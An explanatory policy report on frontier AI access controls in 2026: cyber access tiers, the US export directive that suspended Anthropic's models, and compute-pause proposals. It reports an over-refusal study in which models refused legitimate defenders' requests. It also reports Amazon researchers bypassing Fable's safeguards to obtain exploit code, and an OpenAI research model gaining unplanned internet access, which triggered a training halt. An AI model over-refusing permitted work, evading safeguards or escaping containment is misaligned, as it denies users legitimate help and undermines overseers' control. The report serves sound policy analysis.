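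A few professions may lose the stronger model far more often than that average, since Fable initially passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. If 4 per cent of all sessions triggered a classifier, and all of those sessions came from scientists and security staff who made up 5 per cent of users, those people would lose the stronger model in 80 per cent of their sessions. Anthropic therefore planned a separate programme for selected biologists that would remove the biology safeguards but keep the hacking safeguards. Access in this system depends on the subject as well as on how far Anthropic trusts the user.

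Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the safeguards across many requests, and found none, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic doubts that it can prevent every such method and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch. To help catch them, it keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos, including that of business customers, for 30 days. Days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because of an American export directive, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts.

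### Tiers for security professionals

OpenAI built its own access tiers around GPT-5.5. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published in May, compares responses to the same request at different tiers. A user asks for code that exploits a published flaw, to check that a fix works. The ordinary model refuses and suggests safer alternatives, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable software versions. For a verified defender, the model writes the code. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run the attack against a live target. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

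OpenAI now calls its tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In October, Anthropic replaced the single level of its programme with three (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
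| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review involving the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes | Organisations and adult individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations |

All three Anthropic tiers include the latest Mythos models. In April only about 50 organisations could use Mythos. By late 2026 a volunteer who maintains open-source software could apply with a passport and a paid account, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two days. Its target for Red Team applications was two weeks, but it was missing that target because of high demand. To qualify for Specialized Access, even a company that operates a power station must show that it has authority to test such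 systems, and which tasks the Red Team tier still blocks.

OpenAI is more cautious with its newest models. It says Blue reduces refusals on older models such as GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red approval. Customers need a further approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber. A defender who can't get Red approval must therefore choose between a stronger model that refuses more and an older one that refuses less.

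Both companies also impose security rules on customers. OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. A customer's poor security can defeat the screening process, because someone who steals an approved account doesn't have to pass it.

### Did Mythos justify the restrictions?

A cyberattacker must usually find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to do something forbidden. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on each skill separately.

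The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models as equal, partly because they used an unfinished version of Mythos and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

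It was harder to tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much running them. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

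Government tests support the case for caution. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* records a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In February, the institute estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that pace.

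Sceptics pointed out that no disaster had followed the launch of Mythos, and Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described a measured reaction among security specialists a month later. The lack of a disaster in that month is weak evidence for the sceptics' view, because Anthropic had kept the model from most potential attackers. The results justify restricting exploit writing more than restricting the search for flaws, and the companies' access tiers broadly reflect this. Anthropic's general models will review code and fix known problems, but users need approval to get a working exploit.

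### Blocked defenders and undetected attackers

A model that judges requests by their wording will refuse defenders along with attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defended live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models refused or evaded 12.2 per cent of them. The rate was 34.3 per cent for requests to analyse malware and 43.8 per cent for requests to harden systems (close weaknesses before an attacker can use them).

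The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which users said they were authorised, compared with 11.6 per cent of other requests. When the researchers removed the claim of authorisation from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. The models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. But an attacker can still type "I'm authorised", so a check on the account gives the company better evidence than the user's claim.

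Even an approved user may be unable to start work. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offer researchers AI access or computing power. Nine stated who was eligible, but six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about whether people used it or what they achieved. Lavinda had also won a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team. The university required a review even for free AI tools, and 18 days after requesting it, Lavinda had received only an automatic ticket. This is a single case reported by the person affected, but it shows why counting approvals can overstate how many people benefit.

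There is less evidence about misuse by people who pass the checks. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to analyse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in it involved Fable or Mythos-class models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. This could be because the restrictions worked, or simply because few people had these models for most of the period and Anthropic could count only the misuse it noticed.

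Restrictions inside a tier can also be weak. The security researcher Helton joined an earlier version of Anthropic's programme and reports in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that the ban on writing ransomware was only loosely enforced. Neither company's programme rules give the number of applicants it wrongly refuses or approved users it later removes, so outsiders can't calculate how accurate the screening is.

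### What a good check does to 100,000 applicants

An example shows why these missing figures matter. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a tier and 10 of them are malicious. The company's check stops 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1 | 9 |
| Legitimate | about 95,000 | about 5,000 |

The check is fairly accurate, but it turns away about 555 legitimate users for each attacker it stops because attackers are so rare among applicants.

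Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrongful refusal costs a legitimate user $2,000 in lost time, the 5,000 refusals cost $10 million. The check is then worthwhile if each of the nine attackers would have done more than about $1.1 million of extra harm with the model. One successful ransomware attack on a hospital could easily do that much, while a slightly better phishing email would not. Other harms are harder to put in dollars. Kembery and colleagues warn that tight access can delay safety research, and the delay may do more harm later, when models are more dangerous.

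For the worst harms, one attacker who gets through matters more than 5,000 people turned away. If a single user could cause a catastrophe, a check that misses one attacker in ten is not good enough. The company also needs monitoring that can stop an attacker it has already admitted, or it should not offer the capability.

A second review would help many of the people wrongly refused. Suppose it clears 4,500 of the 5,000 but also admits one more attacker. At $2,000 per wrongful refusal, the appeals save $9 million, which is worthwhile unless the extra attacker would do more damage than that. Unlimited fresh attempts are riskier. If an attacker had a 10 per cent chance each time and could apply every week under a new identity, the chance of admission would pass 50 per cent after seven weeks. A rule that lets people reapply after seven days is therefore safe only if the company can recognise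 returning applicants.

### When a similar model is freely available

The relevant harm is what an attacker can do with the restricted model beyond what the next best tool allows. If this extra harm is $5 million per attacker, stopping nine attackers prevents $45 million of harm, and the $10 million cost of wrongful refusals looks acceptable.

If somebody publishes a free model that gives attackers 90 per cent of the same advantage, the check prevents only $4.5 million of harm. Some of the refused defenders can use the free model too, which lowers the cost of refusing them, but others lack the hardware to run it or work for a hospital or bank that forbids it. If even half of the original cost remains, the check does more harm than good.

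Uren (2026) argued in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that this point had already arrived. RUSI judged that closed models still had an advantage in the hardest exploit work. Both views can be right about different tasks, so a company should relax its access tiers one ability at a time, starting with the abilities that freely downloadable models already have.

### Who should run the tiers?

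The company that sets the access tiers also sells the product. It decides which security firms get a tool that their competitors lack, and it loses money both when it refuses good customers and when a bad one causes a scandal. RUSI criticizes the tiers for developing ad hoc, without shared standards for who sets them, what published criteria apply, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. Anthropic has since published detailed criteria for its security tiers, which answers part of the complaint, but applicants it rejects still have nobody else to turn to.

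*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators administer the tiers and sort users by purpose: learning, exploration or frontier work. A regulator could hear appeals and stop someone banned by one company from applying to the next. It would also need specialists who can tell a penetration tester from an impostor, and to decide quickly enough to help a team responding to an attack.

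## When the government decides who gets access

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. That month the United States government began taking part in those decisions, at first by invitation, then by order, and later through requests that companies had good reason to grant. That summer was an early test of whether a state can control access to AI user by user.

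### A voluntary preview

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify.

A participating company can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it next. Officials had earlier suggested a 90-day preview but set the idea aside, according to the Miami Herald's *White House orders early access to new OpenAI models*.

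The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before the public does. Under the order, a company could hand over a model on 1 September, give it to partners on 1 October and release it to the public months later.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. This is narrower than a ban, because another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

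The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies weaknesses in the order's voluntary design. Major developers could decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. Federal systems storing sensitive details of many companies' models would be an attractive target for spies.

### The order to shut out foreign nationals

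Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

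The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card don't reveal citizenship, and one business account may serve staff from a dozen countries. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but its other models kept running.

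This rule was written to sort users by nationality, but it was broad in practice because nobody had built the identity checks it required.

### A disputed flaw

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's cloud computing. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* relays a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials that Friday.

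Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called.

Anthropic repeated the Amazon tests on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit demonstration. The technique therefore exposed a gap in the safeguards without giving an attacker anything new.

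Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but some outsiders supported it. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Anthropic said that the Commerce Department's testing centre, then known as CAISI, agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extremely strong. Kessler had said that Commerce assesses such risks at the same centre.

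The government was worried about more than this one technique. DW reports that officials feared foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could use advanced models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. An official who learned of a gap three days after the launch might reasonably have wanted the model offline while experts measured the gap.

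That reasoning supports a pause of a few days better than one of nearly three weeks. Anthropic had said on the first evening that other public models could do the same thing, and government testers could have checked that claim quickly. Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger, since the order as written would have shut out a British hospital's security team and let an American criminal keep access.

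### When using a model counts as an export

American export controls cover technology as well as goods. Technology means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign employee, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

Suppose Anthropic employs an Indian engineer on a work visa who can open the file of model weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that her access is probably a release of technology. A Canadian customer who types a question into Fable sees only an answer, not the weights, code or design, but Lutnick's letter treated both kinds of access alike.

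The Commerce Department had long held, however, that a customer's use of software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three of the department's advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the department's website in June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

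Commerce could reply that access leaks technology gradually through distillation. Harvard Law Review considers this a weak argument. The deemed export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the narrower theory that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted whole models, not particular answers.

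Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation allows officials to send an individual company a notice, known as an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence because its exports might serve foreign military intelligence. That regulation covers specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

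These letters are quick and private. Kessler told the committee that the letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications. On 18 June, a bipartisan group of four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act, whether he had held other models to the same standard, and who could restore access.

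Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule on them.

### Mythos returns and OpenAI holds back

On 26 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quotes the letter, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, so the version without hacking safeguards returned first. This made some sense, since the listed organisations operated or defended critical infrastructure, while Fable's users could be anyone.

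Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide computing power for government tests.

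While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers, whom it did not name publicly. It told Fortune (2026) that it shared names with the government and received feedback.

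In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders, businesses and partners abroad. It accepted the limit as the most promising route to a wide release within weeks. In OpenAI's own tests on the code behind two popular web browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

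CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The public got the model on 9 July. One clear advantage of a review before launch over a recall is that no hospital or software company has built anything on the model yet. Fable's customers had three days to start depending on it before they lost it without warning.

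### Orders, requests and pressure

Of the government's main steps that summer, only the June directive bound a company by law.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Preview of new models for up to 30 days | Order to agencies, invitation to companies |
| 12 June | Licence needed before foreign nationals use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Order to Anthropic, with penalties |
| 26 June | Listed organisations regain Mythos 5 | Partial exemption from that order |
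| 26 June | GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 customers | Request to OpenAI |
| 30 June | Controls on both Anthropic models end | Withdrawal of the order |
| August | Framework for testing hacking abilities | Invitation to companies |

When OpenAI got its wide release, a White House official denied having approved it, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". That was legally correct. But Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary route. A company that refuses a request must consider whether a letter like Anthropic's will follow.

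On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner selected for future releases. The administration had also just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse, with private companies to find and fix software flaws. The executive order had given the clearinghouse only that technical job, but a person familiar with the plan said it would also put the White House in charge of deciding who got new models.

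The White House replied that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The GPT-5.6 release shows how officials could say this while still influencing the choice. OpenAI drew up the list of names and was formally free to ignore officials' feedback, but it had little reason to risk it.

### A secret framework and an unexplained list

A White House official said agencies had finished the testing framework by its August deadline, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. On 4 August officials went over the proposal with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that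 the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

One detail emerged when Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt some open models. Yet Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source AI were largely absent from the preview. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right called for publication. A large company that has read the rules can plan its next model around them, which gives it an advantage over smaller rivals that have not seen them.

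The list of trusted partners caused more confusion. In early August, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and noted that nobody had published the criteria. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership in September as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Members get a head start on repairs and an edge over competitors not on the list.

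The government has disclosed little about the list since then. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. A month later the trusted-partner title still had no established criteria, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The commitments reported so far from the White House Accord of 29 September do not cover how officials choose partners.

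Access after release has become more predictable, mainly because of the companies. Under Anthropic's October rules for security professionals, only the highest tier involves a government review, so Anthropic still does most of the vetting for models already on sale. In July, CNBC's sources had led people to expect something different. Early access to unreleased models remains less transparent.

### Defenders, allies and favoured companies

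Two days after the June order, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift it. The Associated Press's *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) summarises their letter. They argued that taking away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" was dangerous when Chinese models were only months behind. They also wrote that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that many of them regularly used other models for the same work.

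These two arguments are in tension. If other models do nearly as well, the order prevented few attacks, but it also harmed defenders less than the experts imply in their letter. The experts' case is strongest on disruption and procedure. Teams that had begun to rely on the models lost them overnight, and the government gave no reason that anyone could check.

Foreign defenders had more to lose, because they could not count on regaining access when American organisations did. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries. After the partial reversal, Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access for its other partners in the United States and abroad.

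RUSI, a British defence and security institute, argues that treating access as a national security issue leads to fragmentation, exclusion and capture. Fragmentation means that companies and governments set their own terms, with no agreed standard for adequate access. RUSI contrasts the classified American threshold with the published legal powers of the EU's AI Office.

Exclusion affects every country except the United States. RUSI expects some of these countries to build their own models and others to rely on open-weight ones, often from China. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The June shutdown gave countries a better reason to do either, but some of the projects RUSI cites were under way months earlier.

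RUSI uses "capture" to mean that the government can shape what a company sells because each company bargains with Washington alone. A company can win contracts by cooperating, and refusing can hurt a company that is already in trouble. Anthropic was in trouble in June, when it was fighting the Pentagon's attempt to declare it a supply chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. The promises it made before Fable's return fit RUSI's account, although Anthropic presented them partly as an extension of nearly two years of joint testing.

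Critics in Congress made a related complaint about favouritism. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the draft Great American AI Act, said that the administration was deciding "company by company" with no law, process or oversight. No public evidence shows that officials chose partners for political reasons, and they restrained OpenAI as well as Anthropic. But outsiders cannot rule out political favouritism, because officials have published no criteria to check the list against.

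Some of the president's allies objected for a different reason. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that the restrictions departed from a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). On the day of CNBC's report, Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks called this "how you lose the AI race". The American policy can't have caused Kimi K3 to catch up, because the policy was five weeks old and the model was trained over several months. But the model's arrival did shorten the time that restrictions on American models could keep such abilities scarce.

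### How to repair the process

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and do not take money from AI developers. But they depend on the Defense Department, so they would be better at correcting technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

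The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A regional water company could then qualify by showing that it runs an essential service, without needing contacts in the White House.

De Mooy focuses on developers' rights. Officials could publish which capabilities trigger a review and keep the tests themselves secret. Export rules did this for decades by stating how long an encryption key could be before controls applied. Once the review period ends, the company could release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give written reasons. The company could then appeal to a different authority.

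Under those rules, Lutnick would have had to describe the flaw in June, and Anthropic could have shown an independent reviewer that other models did the same thing. A fixed deadline might sometimes be too short for a difficult model, but officials could extend the restriction if they were willing to defend it. An organisation denied trusted-partner status would need a similar appeal, which De Mooy's proposal for developers does not provide.

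Officials and companies also need a way to judge how serious a flaw is. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. The companies would be grading flaws in their own products, so a government tester should check the scores.

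These changes would improve decisions but would not settle whether the government has the power to enforce them. Congress could settle that question by requiring tests before release, an option the Congressional Research Service sets out, or by giving officials a clear power to block a model. Anthropic, the only company to have received such an order, says it would support such a power if the law made the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

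## Slowing or stopping AI by limiting computing power

The Commerce Department's June order failed as a targeted rule because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. Pausing AI development by limiting computing power avoids that problem, since the limit applies to how many operations developers can run, regardless of who their customers are.

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Existing designs for these tools differ in who can trigger a slowdown, what would lead them to do so, and how AI development would resume.

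### Why computing power can serve as a brake

Sastry and colleagues consider hardware the easiest point of control because inspectors can find and count chips, sellers can withhold them, and few firms can make them. The supply chain is narrowest at the machines that print the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each, and it buys their optics from a single German firm, Carl Zeiss. A government that controlled the machines could stop the world's stock of advanced chips from growing, but the chips already in use would keep running.

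The effect of a limit depends on which uses of compute it covers. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* cites an estimate that the final training run takes only about 10 per cent of the compute a company uses for research and development (R&D). The estimate is based mainly on one company in one year. If it holds more widely, a limit on large training runs would leave researchers the other 90 per cent, which they use to find better algorithms. A ban on new data centres would be too broad, because it would slow a hospital's chatbot as much as frontier research.

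### A 35-second halt at OpenAI

OpenAI has built a limited way to stop AI work on its own computers. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Frontier training has resumed without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment.

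Under this system, OpenAI halts training after an incident and restarts it when it decides that its repairs are good enough. The halt is fast because OpenAI owns the machines and wants to stop them. The system would not help if OpenAI's managers did not want to stop, and it does not affect competitors.

### Pauses that cover the whole world

Vitalik Buterin's "soft pause" would cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, so any one body could stop them within about a week by withholding its signature, and restarting them would require all three. Buterin intended the pause for when nearly superintelligent AI showed signs of causing catastrophic damage, and the bodies would have to judge when that was happening.

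*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that blocks only the largest training runs. It mentions two kinds of limit from regulatory proposals: 10²⁵ operations for a training run, and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would complete 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. A cluster a hundred times smaller would need just under four months, so a limit on cluster size alone would not stop a developer willing to wait that long.

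The button combines technical limits in the hardware, records that trace chips from factory to user, and laws such as export controls and production quotas. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money in advance, and auditors later look for evasion.

A limit on computing power restricts any training run that exceeds it, whether or not anyone has seen the model do something dangerous. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer this to testing for dangerous abilities, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. As algorithms improve, a fixed limit allows more capable models, so an expert panel would revise it. If a new model matched the previous best test scores with less compute, the panel could lower the limit. To raise the limit, the panel would need evidence that larger models are safe, which these scores do not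 provide.

Other proposals would ban large-scale AI research as well as large training runs, so that better algorithms do not undermine the pause. The AI Futures Project calls the "shut it all down" version Plan S. A related proposal from September 2026 borrows from the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. An authority would limit models and chips so that a skilled rogue team would need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. If someone leaked a much more efficient algorithm, the authority could lower the limits and order companies to destroy the weights of their best models. A ban like this would last until governments agreed that researchers had learned to build more capable systems safely.

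### Plan A's threat to destroy data centres

Plan A, the proposed American–Chinese agreement, holds back new algorithms but lets the supply of chips grow. Compute is easier to guard than algorithms, and having more of it lets companies choose safer designs that need more operations to do the same work.

Mutually assured compute destruction is a proposal meant to deter the United States and China from breaking an agreement that limits how they use their AI chips. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. A country that detected a violation would stop sending these messages and destroy the other's data centres.

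The United States could not defend a site in Mongolia, but it could wreck the equipment before China seized it. One of the plan's authors argues that more distant sites would make a war over the chips more likely, or tempt each side to leave them running because an attack would not be worth it.

To restart, each country would fall back on a smaller agreed stock of chips in "cold storage", divided to reflect the balance of power before the deal. Tom Davidson gives the plan's figures in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. In 2040 the United States would hold 35 per cent of the world's compute and China 20 per cent, but their shares in cold storage would be 80 and 8 per cent. A collapse of the deal would therefore reduce China from more than half of America's compute to a tenth of it.

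### How stockpiled chips could speed up a later race

Davidson's main objection is that Plan A builds up "dry tinder". The agreement is meant to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. But the chips that accumulate under the agreement would make such an explosion much quicker if the agreement failed.

In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

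| If the agreement fails in | Growth in compute since 2030 | Speed-up | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 5² = 25 times | about 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 5⁴ = 625 times | about 14 hours |

Unused algorithms add to the danger. Companies would publish algorithms that regulators then forbid them to use, so a government that broke the agreement could adopt all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try this.

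How much this matters depends on what would happen otherwise. If an intelligence explosion without Plan A would almost certainly end in disaster, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the plan could create a new danger.

Mutual destruction must therefore work within hours or days, and Davidson doubts that it would. A government could tamper with the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of expert-level AI systems to search it for weaknesses. It could also disable the shutdown functions in its chips and fly in troops to defend its data centres. If Europe caught up, the United States might have to rely on China to destroy some of Europe's chips.

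His greatest worry is that a government would detect a violation, have the means to respond and decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation. The same fear would discourage a government from enforcing Plan A, since a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, or the rival could quickly rebuild. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the physical economy would be far stronger.

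Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the attack without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of both economies before anyone could stop the attack.

Davidson leans instead towards freezing chip production first and allowing slow progress in software. Governments could add chips later if software proved too hard to make safe, but they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable chips already built. However, software leaks more easily to secret projects, and small, efficient models may be harder to monitor than large ones that write out their reasoning. Davidson is unsure which plan is safer. Still, his argument for keeping options open is a good reason to delay the largest build-up of chips until inspectors have shown that they can detect violations quickly.

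### Slowing American companies first

An agreement with China might take years. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four ways for the US government to slow its own companies in the meantime:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies would use all their compute to serve outside customers, or leave it idle.
2. **Minimum shares.** At least 70 per cent of compute would serve outside customers and 25 per cent would go to published safety research. That leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable.
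3. **A delay.** Companies could use a model in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
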